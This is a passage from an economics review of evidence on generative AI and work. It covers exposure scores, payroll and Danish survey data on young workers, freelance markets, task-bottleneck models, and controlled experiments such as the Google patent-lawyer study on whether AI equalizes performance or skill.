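AI has since progressed faster than that passage suggests. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, cite software engineering tests on which AI's score rose from 4.4 percent in 2023 to 71.7 percent in 2024. By late 2026, AI models could produce original mathematical research, do many software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more and, less reliably, control robots. In his lecture slides *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, Autor (2026) now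 treats the ability to acquire tacit knowledge as what separates AI from traditional computing.

This leaves the theory without a simple test for which tasks machines will take over. An economist in 1980 could ask whether a programmer could write down the steps of a task. No equally clear question identifies what a machine can learn from examples, so researchers have rated tasks and occupations one at a time.

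### How economists score exposure to AI

An exposure score estimates how far a technology could perform or assist with an occupation's tasks. Michael Webb built an early one in 2020 by looking for verb-noun pairs, such as "diagnose disease," that appear in both AI patents and job descriptions. Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans asked people how closely each of several AI applications, such as image recognition, relates to human abilities, such as understanding speech. They gave high scores to occupations that depend on the related abilities.

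Many recent studies use a score that Tyna Eloundou and co-authors developed for language models. People and the model GPT-4 separately rated the tasks that O\*NET lists for each occupation. A task counts as directly exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it takes without lowering quality. It counts as indirectly exposed if that would require additional software built around the model. The usual score gives half weight to indirect exposure:

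$$β = E_1 + 0.5\,E_2$$

$E_1$ and $E_2$ are the shares of an occupation's tasks in the two groups. If an occupation has ten equally important tasks, of which three are directly exposed and four indirectly, its score is 0.3 + (0.5 × 0.4), or 0.5. A score of 0.5 doesn't mean that half of the jobs will disappear, or even that anyone in the occupation uses AI.

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compared exposure scores from many studies and found growing agreement that higher-paid occupations are more exposed. Routine work, by contrast, was concentrated in the middle of the pay scale. Language models work with text and code, and reading, writing and analysis take up much of the day in well-paid office jobs. In the American data that Brynjolfsson and colleagues use, no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35 percent college graduates.

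If AI reduced demand for exposed tasks as computers did for routine ones, the losses would fall more heavily on well-paid workers and could narrow some wage gaps. But exposure scores don't measure whether AI will replace the people who do these tasks or make them more valuable. The scores also overlap with older measures of routine work. Bank tellers, file clerks and bookkeepers rank fairly high for exposure to AI, so a decline in their jobs could come from AI or from earlier computer technology.

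The scores may understate the risk for some workers. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that workers in an occupation with little exposure can still suffer if people displaced from a highly exposed one can easily move into it. Acemoglu and Restrepo described the same ripple effect for earlier automation.

### From exposure to use

Henseke (2026), in *From Exposure to Adoption*, found that workers in occupations more exposed to generative AI were much more likely to use it for their jobs. He analyzed face-to-face interviews with about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries. In 2024, 12 percent of them used generative AI at work, with national figures ranging from under 3 percent to about 25 percent. The link between exposure and use was stronger for workers who had a university education, did abstract tasks or had a say in how their workplace was run, but it did not clearly differ between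 routine and non-routine work.

Henseke also tested whether AI use had changed the tasks people did. Workers whose jobs are already changing may be more likely to try AI, so Henseke compared similar occupations in countries with different rates of adoption. There was no detectable effect on the tasks that workers said they had gained or lost because of new technology. However, most of the interviews took place in the first half of 2024, and the questions about changing tasks were not specific to AI. The result is consistent with an early stage in which people had begun to use AI but employers had not yet reorganized work around it.

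AI companies have more detailed records of use. Anthropic publishes an index that matches conversations with its AI model, Claude, to O\*NET tasks and labels many of the conversations "automation" or "augmentation." A conversation counts as automation if the user hands over a task and takes the result, and as augmentation if the user revises a draft with Claude or asks for an explanation.

In the research on patents, by contrast, "augmentation" means technology that can raise demand for an occupation's work. Working with a chatbot doesn't necessarily do that. Suppose translators revise drafts with Claude and each finishes twice as many letters a day. The company's index would record augmentation, but an agency whose clients order no more letters would need half as many translators. Conversely, a programmer who hands all the testing of a new product to Claude might help their employer grow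 and hire more programmers.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues now write "complementary usage" instead of "augmentation," because augmenting technology has a different formal meaning in growth theory. The category still relies on Anthropic's classification of conversations, and employment data are needed to determine whether a style of use complements labor.

### Young workers in American payrolls

The most influential employment evidence comes from the records of ADP, which processes payrolls for more than 26 million American workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed firms that appeared in these records every month from January 2021 to June 2026 and together had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees. They divided occupations into five groups by Eloundou's exposure score and compared employment among workers of different ages.

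Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed of five occupation groups and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (89 workers instead of 110 for every 100 at the start). By the same measure, the gap was 15 percent in July 2025. The first version of the study reported a 13 percent decline, but it used a regression that adjusted for changes at each firm, so comparing 13 with 19 overstates how much the gap has grown.

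Older workers had no comparable gap. Total employment at these firms grew by about 6 percent over the period, and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations, so the figures are not evidence of mass job loss. Young workers in exposed occupations did not leave their jobs at a higher rate than before, but employers hired fewer of them. A decline in hiring had also accounted for much of the earlier fall in routine employment. Base pay followed similar trends in more and less exposed occupations, although the records omit bonuses and shares, which matter most in highly paid jobs.

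Occupations exposed to AI also differ from the rest in many other ways. The table shows how many percentage points less employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth, after adjusting for some of these differences. Asterisks mark estimates statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

| Differences between occupations allowed for | Firms present since 2018 | Firms present since 2021 |
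|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9* | −19.3* |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8* | −17.4* |
| Remote work | −15.2* | −18.5* |
| Share of college graduates | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| All three | −8.0 | −5.1 |

Allowing for education cuts the gap by half or more. Pandemic school closures may have left recent graduates less prepared, or demand for graduates may have weakened for other reasons. But if AI is best at what people learn in college, the share of graduates in an occupation is partly another measure of exposure, and adjusting for it removes some of the effect of AI. Among occupations with few graduates, employment of young workers still fell in the most exposed ones and rose in the least exposed, which is evidence against education being the whole explanation.

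The timing is also ambiguous. Employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed occupations from 2018–2019 to mid-2020, because office work continued during the pandemic while much other work stopped. It has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 or so reversed the earlier gain, which was gone by the time ChatGPT came out. The other 17 are harder to explain as a return to normal, but any lasting change that began around 2022 could have caused them. Morgan Frank and co-authors found that prospects in AI-exposed jobs were already getting worse before ChatGPT.

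Other critics point to particular causes. Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet emphasize the 2022 rise in interest rates, which made expansion more expensive for employers. The gap kept widening long after rates peaked, which weakens this explanation. However, the table's measure of interest-rate sensitivity comes from earlier decades and mainly captures effects on goods production, so it may miss effects on office jobs. Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler used data from online profiles and job postings and found that remote work accounts for much of the link between exposure and hiring. The link remained when Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the same method to payroll data.

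Anthropic's usage index provides the evidence most specific to AI. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew by about 10 percentage points less for each standard deviation increase in automation, meaning use in which people hand tasks over to Claude. The difference was about 4 points for workers aged 26 to 30 and close to zero at older ages. Complementary use had no clear relationship with young workers' employment and a small positive one with employment of workers in their forties. Neither interest rates nor remote work would obviously produce this pattern. But occupations where people can hand over whole tasks to AI may also be easier to reorganize or move abroad.

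The largest doubt is about how well ADP's clients represent the country, because they include too many large firms and too many exposed jobs. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap in employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations was about 13 percentage points for young workers in the ADP data. In the American Community Survey it was only 2 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, with gaps of 23 and 21 points, but disagree on education, health care and public administration, where the survey shows exposed occupations growing much faster than less exposed ones. Revisions to the survey's population estimates explain part of the disagreement.

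Young people have therefore probably lost ground in exposed white-collar jobs, but the 19 percent figure does not apply to the whole economy, and AI may not account for all of it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and do not claim to have measured a causal effect.

### What happened at workplaces that adopted chatbots

An accounting firm that uses AI every day can have the same exposure score as one that has banned it. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) could tell such firms apart by linking surveys of Danish workers to government records of their jobs, hours and earnings. Their late-2024 survey covered 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 highly exposed occupations, including software developers, journalists, teachers and office clerks.

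Many workplaces had made serious efforts to adopt chatbots. Where employers encouraged their use, bought a business version and provided training, 93 percent of workers had used one at work, 28 percent used one daily and 19 percent reported saving more than an hour a day. Where employers did none of these things, about 40 percent had tried one and 7 percent used one daily. About 8 percent of users at workplaces without employer initiatives, and 17 percent at workplaces with them, reported new tasks such as checking AI output and writing rules for its use.

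Humlum and Vestergaard compared people who did and did not use chatbots, before and after ChatGPT appeared, and found average effects on earnings, hours and wages close to zero. They ruled out average effects larger than 2 percent in either direction. The same was true of daily users and of people who reported large time savings. In an earlier version of the paper, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) estimated average time savings of only 3 percent and noted that little of the gain passed into wages.

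Users were more likely to have changed occupations. The earnings of those who did grew 12 percentage points more than those of other employed workers, but they were too few to change the average. Chatbots may have helped them do unfamiliar work, but ambitious people may also be quicker to try a new tool and to look for a better job.

Employment of young workers in exposed occupations fell in Denmark, as it had in the United States. The decline was no larger at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at those that did not, and the workplaces that encouraged it did not change their hiring or dismissals. This is the strongest evidence against attributing the early decline to AI, because if chatbots were replacing junior staff, employment would normally fall more where employers encouraged their use.

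AI could still have played a part. If accounting firms expect AI to do trainees' work within a few years, they may stop hiring trainees before they adopt it. A firm that uses AI well can also take customers from a firm without AI, which then cuts jobs. Comparing workplaces that use AI with those that don't would miss the first effect and could misread the second. The records are good evidence about the first two years of chatbots, but they end in December 2024, before the release of many systems that can carry out long tasks on their own, so they are weak evidence about 2026.

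### Graduates, office jobs and freelancers in 2026

If AI had sharply reduced the number of first jobs, unemployment should have risen among new graduates looking for them. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for such a rise in the Current Population Survey for June, July and August 2026. They compared people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and were no longer in education to the same group in earlier summers, to older graduates and to young people without degrees.

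Unemployment among recent graduates did not jump in summer 2026, and it did not rise significantly relative to either comparison group. There was still no significant increase when the measure included people who wanted a job but were not actively searching, although this raised the rate itself by nearly 2 percentage points. A sudden collapse in graduate employment is therefore unlikely. But the baseline is the previous four years, so it would already include any gradual loss of jobs since 2022. Graduates who cannot find the AI-exposed jobs they trained for may also take other work, perhaps in a shop or restaurant, and would then count as employed.

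*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) cites a more alarming estimate from a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, an organization that former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo helped found. The report puts white-collar employment 1.5 million below where it would be if its 2005 to 2019 growth trend had continued. White-collar jobs have fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million. The fall was observed, but the 1.5 million shortfall depends on the assumption that the earlier trend would have continued. The researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may also have contributed.

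Freelance markets may respond sooner, because a client can stop ordering one task without dismissing anyone. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that, in studies of online platforms, demand for easily replaced skills such as writing and translation fell by 20 to 50 percent. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) compares people's uses of ChatGPT with clients' requests on the freelance marketplace Upwork.

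For each of 63 categories of work, researchers divided its share of ChatGPT use in late 2025 by its share of Upwork postings in early 2023. Categories with a high ratio mostly lost share on Upwork and those with a low ratio more often gained, a pattern that held for 43 of the 63. Postings for content writing, one of the most common uses of ChatGPT, fell at more than twice the rate of Upwork postings overall. Video and animation gained share.

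The exceptions were six categories that gained share of Upwork's postings despite heavy ChatGPT use and 14 that lost share despite light use. Web development, for example, made up less than half a percent of sampled ChatGPT conversations, but its share of postings fell by about 2 percentage points between early 2025 and early 2026. People may have used other AI tools for it or moved the work elsewhere. A category can also gain share without gaining work if the total number of postings falls.

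Clients who asked for AI skills or wanted AI output improved also combined tasks in less familiar ways, and they offered budgets about 52 percent higher than those for other projects in the same category and month. All six researchers work for OpenAI or Upwork, which both benefit from the idea that AI creates valuable work for people. Posted budgets can also differ from what clients pay, so the study is better evidence that clients are changing which tasks they buy together than of how much freelancers earn.

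### Redrawing the boundary

One response to these findings is to keep the task framework but change the list of tasks that machines can do. In Acemoglu and Autor's model of three skill groups, for instance, machines that take over complex tasks would lower the relative pay of highly skilled workers. The new tasks in Danish workplaces resemble the reinstatement effect, and reduced hiring of young workers may be an early sign of displacement.

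This position is hard to refute because the theory's boundary can be redrawn after each advance. The theory can then explain what happened, but it cannot predict which jobs will be affected next. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the new boundary may lie between codified knowledge, which people can learn from textbooks and written procedures, and tacit knowledge, which comes from practice. They scored occupations on both and found that young workers' employment grew more slowly where codified knowledge mattered more, while experienced workers' employment grew faster where tacit knowledge mattered more.

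Polanyi's distinction would then survive in a weaker form. A language model can learn from whatever people have written, even if they never reduced it to rules, but much of what a nurse or site manager knows was never written down. The evidence for this is thin so far. After controlling for education, the result for tacit knowledge is still statistically significant, but the result for codified knowledge is not. A machine that can practice, or learn from recordings of people at work, could also acquire this unwritten knowledge.

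### Spreading expertise

Autor argued in 2024 that AI could let more people do work now reserved for highly trained experts. With good guidance from AI, people with moderate training might make some of the decisions now left to doctors or lawyers. This could restore middle-paid jobs and make expert services cheaper. It would also hurt experts whose pay depends on their skills being scarce, as in Autor and Thompson's model of expertise.

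The argument depends on which tasks AI makes easier. In the 2026 slides, Autor considers a technology that helps middle-skilled workers a lot with simple tasks, less with complex ones and not at all with the hardest. In the three-group model, these workers take over more tasks, but mostly from *low-skilled* workers. For example, a paralegal who can process forms twice as fast competes with clerks who process them, but is no better able to argue a case in court.

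The result changes if each worker is matched with one indivisible job, such as running a company or handling a lawsuit, instead of a range of tasks. Improving middling lawyers then makes them closer substitutes for the best ones, which reduces what the best can charge, so this version, like the first, does not benefit everyone. Autor thinks it captures a common intuition about AI that has not yet been formally worked out.

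Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs instead argue that who gains most from AI depends on whether it can work alone. In their model, less knowledgeable people handle ordinary problems and pass the hard ones to more knowledgeable people. AI that only gives advice helps the least knowledgeable most. AI that can also do the work competes with them, while the most knowledgeable gain by supervising many machines. Total output is higher with autonomous AI, so the model implies a trade-off between output and equality. Autor considers the model elegant but "profoundly reductive."

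The Danish results give Autor's hope only limited support. Chatbot users who changed occupations tended to move into better-paid ones, but most often into IT support and clerical jobs. These jobs don't require formal credentials, so the moves don't show that AI can open medicine or law to people with less training.

### Linked tasks and bottlenecks

Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb accept tasks as a starting point but object to adding them up. Gans begins *The Last Ten Per Cent* with a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that if AI does 90 percent of a job, people will do the remaining 10 percent. An exposure score of 90 percent is compatible with either a better job with the same number of workers or the same job with far fewer.

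Their model builds on Michael Kremer's O-ring theory, in which one weak part spoils the whole product. Suppose a radiologist spends four hours a day reading scans and four consulting with doctors. The quality of each task equals the hours spent on it, and the value of the day's work is the two qualities multiplied together, or 4 × 4 = 16. If AI reads the scans at the same quality, the radiologist can consult for eight hours, and the value rises to 4 × 8 = 32. If the AI's quality is only 1, the value falls to 1 × 8 = 8, and the hospital is better off without it.

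Gans uses the term "focus mechanism" for the gain from concentrating on fewer tasks. When AI takes over one task, the worker can concentrate on the remaining one, which makes it more valuable. The mechanism also implies that automation may arrive in bursts, since automating one task changes the return to automating the next. Two occupations with the same average exposure can therefore have quite different futures, depending on whether their unexposed tasks are essential.

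Radiology, the usual example, shows that a forecast based on one task can be badly wrong about a job. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* reports that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said ten years ago that people should stop training radiologists. American regulators have since cleared more than 500 AI products for medical imaging, and radiologists are in short supply. But an aging population also needs more scans, so the shortage does not prove that AI made radiologists more valuable.

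Employers can also change which tasks make up a job. A hospital could combine consulting and checking the AI's work in one job, or give the checking to a new specialist. Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu argue that the outcome depends on how easily a task can be separated from the rest of the job. Much of this change would not appear in payroll data organized by fixed occupations, nor would longer hours or more intense work for the same pay.

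The bottleneck argument applies to whole economies as well. Autor's slides present a formula by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti for the case where machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share *s* of costs, while other inputs stay the same:

$$\frac{Y_{\text{new}}}{Y_{\text{old}}} = \left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{σ/(1-σ)}$$

When the elasticity of substitution between tasks (*σ*) is below 1, the tasks that are not automated limit how much output can grow. Software accounts for about 2 percent of the American economy. If *σ* is 0.5, unlimited free software would raise output by only about 2 percent, because everything else would still take as much effort as before. At the same elasticity, unlimited output from tasks that make up half of all costs would only double production. A model of automated AI research by Tom Davidson and co-authors can produce explosive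 growth, but it assumes an elasticity of 1 between tasks within each sector, which rules out such bottlenecks.

### If AI can do every task

Bottlenecks protect workers only while some necessary tasks still require people. Autor's slides compare an economy where this is true with one where AI can do every task of economic value. With a single group of workers, the two cases are

$$Y = Q^{1-a} L^{a} \qquad \text{and} \qquad Y = A\,(Q + κL)$$

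*Q* is computing power, *L* is labor, *a* is the importance of tasks that only people can do, and *A* is productivity. In the right-hand equation, *κ* is the amount of computing it would take to replace one worker.

In the left-hand economy, the wage is *aY*/*L*, so it rises with output. If more computing power doubles output, wages double too, because the growing economy still needs the work people do. In the right-hand economy, the wage is *Aκ*, the value of the computing that a worker saves. More computers raise output but not this value, so the wage stays the same.

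Suppose ten workers each produce 6 units and computers produce 40, for a total of 100. Labor receives 60 percent of income. If computers later produce 940, total output is 1,000, each worker still earns 6, and labor's share has fallen to 6 percent. There is still enough work for everyone, and wages need not fall. But output would drop by only 6 percent if everyone stopped working, and most income would go to whoever owns the computers.

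The employment records so far are consistent with both equations. Employment of experienced workers has held up in exposed occupations, as it would if people still did the tasks that limit output. It would also have held up if AI had not learned those tasks yet.

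## Generative AI: evidence from controlled experiments

Studies based on payroll records and surveys compare people who may differ in many ways other than their use of AI. For example, exposed occupations employ more graduates than others, and Danish workers who chose to use chatbots may have been more ambitious than colleagues who did not. In a controlled experiment, researchers choose at random who gets the tool. If they give it to a random half of 200 accountants and ask all of them to check the same accounts, the two halves should be similar on average in ability and motivation. Any difference in their work that is too large to be chance must then come from the tool. An experiment can also show which workers gain most, whereas an exposure score is the same for everyone in an occupation.

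### Early results: the least experienced gained most

Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang of MIT published the best-known early experiment in *Science* in 2023. They gave 453 college-educated professionals two short writing tasks typical of their occupations, such as a press release or a delicate email to staff. After the first task, a randomly chosen half signed up for ChatGPT and could use it for the second. People from the same occupations graded the texts without knowing who had used it. Participants with ChatGPT took about 40 percent less time and got grades about 18 percent higher. The gap between strong and weak writers also narrowed.

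Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, in *Generative AI at Work*, studied about 5,200 customer support agents at a software company. An AI tool read their chats with customers and suggested replies. The company introduced the tool in stages, so the economists compared agents who had it with agents who were still waiting for it. This evidence is weaker than random assignment would provide, because managers may have had reasons for the order, but it covers months of ordinary work. Agents with the tool solved about 15 percent more problems per hour, and the least skilled and least experienced solved about 30 percent more. The best agents became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work declined slightly.

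The tool had learned from past conversations which replies tended to solve customers' problems, so it passed the habits of the best agents on to beginners. Much of this was tacit knowledge, which programmers could not have written into older software.

Trials with law students gave similar results. Legal Futures' *AI helps lawyers complete work quicker, study finds* reports that in a trial with 60 students, GPT-4 helped less skilled students the most on the tasks where it was most useful. One Useful Thing's *Everyone is above average* describes another trial, in which students near the bottom of the class caught up with those at the top, who did slightly worse with AI than without it.

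Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues put typical productivity gains at 20 to 60 percent in controlled trials and 15 to 30 percent in field experiments. They find that on simple tasks, which more than 70 percent of the studies use, inexperienced workers tend to gain the most, while results on complex tasks are mixed. They also warn that some participants paste in the AI's answer unchanged. If everyone does this, their scores will converge regardless of their own ability.

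Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, gave realistic consulting tasks to 758 knowledge workers and found that AI improved performance on some tasks but worsened it on others that seemed about equally difficult. An experiment with one task is therefore a poor guide to AI's effect on a whole job.

### Why this looked like computerization in reverse

In his 2024 slides, Autor says computerization raised the value of elite experts, such as doctors and engineers, and pushed middle-skill workers into jobs such as cleaning and food service. The early AI experiments seemed to show the opposite. They covered mental, nonroutine work, and the people who were less skilled at it gained the most.

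Research on computerization mostly compares pay across occupations, while the experiments compare output within one, so their results are not quite comparable. A narrower gap in output also does not necessarily raise beginners' pay. Suppose a new support agent solves two problems an hour and an experienced one solves three. If a tool raises only the beginner's output, by 30 percent to 2.6, the experienced agent's advantage falls from 50 percent to about 15 percent. An employer who can easily find beginners may respond by paying experienced agents less.

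The early studies also mostly measured what people produced while using the tool. The study of support agents was a partial exception. During occasional AI outages, the agents still worked faster than they had before the AI was introduced. That suggests they had learned something, but most experiments did not test for this.

### The experiment with patent lawyers

Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?*, tested professionals on patent drafting both with and without AI. Autor's six co-authors work for Google. A patent's claims define what the inventor controls, and a careless word can narrow them. Lawyers usually need years of supervised practice to write good claims.

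Junghwan Park (2026), in a summary for a Korean developer forum, reports that the researchers invited 24 law firms that regularly handle patents for Google, and 11 took part. They randomly split 133 of the firms' lawyers into a group of 90, who got an AI drafting tool for three months, and a group of 43, who kept using their normal legal software. The tool, which Google had not yet released, could rewrite a passage, insert new text, find inconsistencies and comment on a draft from the viewpoint of an editor or an expert.

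For the drafting tests, lawyers received an inventor's notes and drawings for a fictional invention and wrote further claims and a description. For the last test, they corrected a faulty draft without AI. Some errors were obvious to a specialist, such as calling a part "essential," which can limit the patent to products that include it. Two lawyers from an independent firm, without knowing who had AI access, scored each piece of work from 1 to 5 on enforceability, accuracy, completeness, clarity and "strategic ambiguity," meaning claims broad and flexible enough to protect the invention well.

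The table gives the difference between lawyers with and without AI access, in standard deviations of the control group's scores.

| Test | AI allowed | Completed: AI group / control group | Advantage of AI group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft after about 10 days | AI group only | 70 / 35 | +0.34 |
| Harder draft after about 90 days | AI group only | 67 / 31 | +0.38 |
| Correcting a faulty draft after about 90 days | Nobody | 62 / 29 | Seniors +0.45; juniors no average gain |

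An advantage of 0.34 standard deviations would move a typical lawyer up roughly 10 places in a ranking of 100. Juniors (lawyers with less than seven years' experience) gained more than seniors on the drafts. On the correction test, seniors who had used AI did better on average than seniors who had not, but juniors who had used it did not. Juniors' scores were more spread out, with more strong scores and more weak ones, as Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* explains.

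### Equal performance and equal skill

AI can equalize lawyers' performance, meaning what they produce with the tool, without equalizing their skill, meaning what they can do alone. Suppose a junior and a senior lawyer each hand in an excellent draft written with AI, but only the senior would have noticed if a claim had been too narrow. A manager who sees only the drafts may conclude that the two are equally ready to supervise others.

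Autor told Lichtenberg (2026), in *The economist behind the 'China shock' tackles Gen Z's AI paradox*, that AI is "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer." He explained that experienced lawyers can learn from the tool because they already have a mental model of good work. A senior can ask why an unexpected suggestion is better or worse, while a junior may accept it because it reads well. The wider spread among juniors could mean that some studied the suggestions and others merely accepted them, but the scores do not measure how anyone used the tool.

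"No average gain" means only that juniors with AI did about as well on the correction test as juniors without it. Both groups may have learned a good deal in three months of practice. The lawyers took the test only once, so the study cannot measure how much any of them improved, and it does not show that AI eroded juniors' skills.

### How precise the results are

Only 24 juniors took the correction test, 17 with AI access and 7 without. If scores vary as much within each group as in the whole control group, the 95 percent margin of error for juniors is roughly

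$$1.96 \times \sqrt{1/17 + 1/7} \approx 0.9$$

standard deviations in either direction. An average of zero is therefore compatible with a large gain or a large loss. By the same calculation, the margin for the 67 seniors is about 0.5, slightly more than their estimated gain of 0.45. The margin for the *difference* between seniors and juniors is about 1, so the claim that AI widens skill gaps is a plausible hypothesis rather than an established result. Even the drafting gains have margins of about 0.4, though the two estimates agree. Adjusting for firm and experience could make all of these margins smaller.

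*AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (2025), the experiment's public registration, gives a planned sample of up to 350 participants. It mentions junior and expert lawyers but does not set the boundary at seven years, the cutoff that Google's lawyers recommended as standard in the profession. Random assignment instead balanced the groups by each firm's median experience, which protects less against a chance imbalance among juniors. The graders agreed only moderately, with correlations between 0.47 and 0.59. Dropout is less of a concern because about two-thirds of each group completed the final test, although those who stayed may differ from those who left.

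The test may have favored senior lawyers, because reviewing other people's drafts is closer to their normal work. Nobody in the AI group had to write a draft without AI at the end, so juniors could have become better at unaided drafting without the study detecting it. Because the faulty draft was AI-generated, part of the seniors' gain may have come from practice at spotting the mistakes AI tends to make.

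### Google's role

Google made the tool, conducted the study and paid its direct costs. The participating firms also depend on Google for business. Autor is a visiting fellow at Google, and company representatives described the paper to Lichtenberg as independent research that Autor did as part of the fellowship. MIT's human-subjects committee determined that MIT was not engaged in the research. According to the registration, the AI group was twice as large as the control group partly because of Google's goals for acquiring users.

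These ties matter most for the drafting result, which is good publicity for an AI company. Preregistration and blind grading by an outside firm reduce the room for bias. The result for juniors is much less flattering, so Google had little commercial reason to emphasize it. But Google chose the tool, the firms and many details of the tests. An independent team could usefully repeat the experiment with more juniors.

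### Other experiments on learning with AI

Several studies find that non-experts can learn from AI. Lira and colleagues (2025) had people practice writing cover letters. Those who practiced with AI did better on an unaided test a day later than those who practiced alone. But they did no better than people who only read an AI-written letter they could not edit, so they seem to have learned from a good example rather than from working with the tool. The American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* discusses research by Daniel Schwarcz in which law students who used AI early on did better later without it. The law students' result is the closest contrast with the junior patent lawyers, although the students had a shorter task and less practice to lose.

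In a randomized experiment by Germán Reyes and co-authors, students with AI access learned more about a topic, and the gain lasted at least a week. Their essays hardly improved while they had AI but were better a week later, when they wrote alone. Students who asked AI to explain ideas gained more than those who had it generate text. The second group's essays were better only while they had access. This comparison is less reliable than the main result because students chose how to use AI, and the more diligent ones may have chosen explanations. AI access also made students more likely to break the rules during the later test, so some of the apparent learning may have been cheating.

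Other experiments show harm. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin of Anthropic asked software developers to learn an unfamiliar code library. Those with AI averaged 50 percent on a quiz afterwards, and those without it averaged 67 percent. Participants who handed the whole task to the AI did poorly, while some who asked it questions and tried to understand the answers did well. Engineer's Codex, a programming blog, objects that the quiz followed a 35-minute tutorial, didn't include writing code, and wasn't followed by a later test. The results therefore cover learning in a single session and don't show how using AI over a career would affect skill.

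Control over when to use AI may also affect learning. INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* describes research with chess learners in which everyone got AI tips at key moments and some could also ask for help at any time. On-demand help could reduce practice and long-term progress, even when learners knew it was bad for them.

Experience does not always protect people either. Scientific American reports on a study of experienced doctors in Poland who used AI to find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. After their clinics introduced AI, the share of unaided examinations in which they found such growths fell from about 28 to 22 percent. The study compared results before and after, without random assignment, so the patients or the workload could also have changed. Still, the result is the opposite of what happened to senior patent lawyers. This may be because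 lawyers have to judge a drafting tool's suggestions, whereas doctors can wait for the system to highlight a growth.

These studies support the idea that learning depends on how people use AI more than they support a general rule that seniors gain and juniors do not. People learned more when AI supplied an example or explanation and they still did some of the thinking. However, most of the experiments lasted only hours or days, and the patent study is unusual in following professionals for three months.

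### Why higher productivity does not settle wages or jobs

None of these experiments could measure how pay changes when a whole occupation adopts AI. The patent lawyers received their usual hourly rate for the tests however good their drafts were. The market price of work also doesn't change when only a few people get the tool by lottery, but if every law firm can draft twice as fast, clients may expect to pay less.

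Even inside firms, higher productivity may not change jobs quickly. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, by Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, reports a six-month experiment with 7,137 workers at 66 firms. Those who used the AI tool spent two fewer hours a week on email, but there was no detectable change in the amount or mix of their tasks. Employers had little opportunity to redesign jobs when only some of their staff had the tool.

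The effect on employment depends partly on demand for the output. A client with a fixed number of inventions may not buy more patents when patents become cheaper. *AI as Normal Technology* argues that in litigation, however, cheaper work can lead to more of it, because each side tries to outdo the other. Searching digital documents could have made lawsuits cheaper, but litigators used the growing number of documents to drive up their opponents' costs.

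Wages also depend on how many other people can now do the work, as in Autor and Thompson's model of expertise. The patent study does not test this directly, because all its participants were already patent lawyers. An experiment with 78 employees of the trading firm IG Group compared analysts who regularly wrote about investments with marketing and technology staff. AI cut writing time by 75 percent, but people who knew the subject still wrote better articles, according to AI Productivity's *AI Cut Writing Time 75% but Couldn't Close the Expertise Gap*.

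AI may also reduce the number of people needed for a task without enabling outsiders to do it. *The Cybernetic Teammate*, an experiment with 791 professionals at Procter & Gamble, found that individuals with AI developed product ideas as good as those of two-person teams without it. The experiment cannot show whether the company would use that gain to employ fewer people or to pursue twice as many ideas.

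Finally, a tool that helps a worker today may later do the task alone. The patent study compared lawyers with AI to lawyers without it and included no drafts written by AI alone, so it does not measure how much the lawyers added. A 2025 benchmark study, covered in LawNext's *AI Tools Match or Exceed Human Lawyers in Contract Drafting Benchmark Study*, compared AI tools with in-house lawyers averaging 10 years' experience, on tasks mostly of junior to middling difficulty. Some of the tools did at least as well as the lawyers. Current and former in-house lawyers from Google and Meta, which both develop AI, now say that experienced attorneys in blind tests often prefer AI-drafted patents to human ones. They made this claim at a conference, as Law360's *Tech In-House Attys Say AI Rivals Humans At Writing Patents* reports.

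Nordqvist (2026) points out in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience* that the US patent office holds lawyers responsible for the accuracy of what they file, so they would still have a role. But their work would shift from writing drafts to checking them. Law firms would then need fewer juniors to write drafts, when employers are already hiring fewer young people in some occupations exposed to AI. The firms would also have to find another way to train the people who check the drafts.
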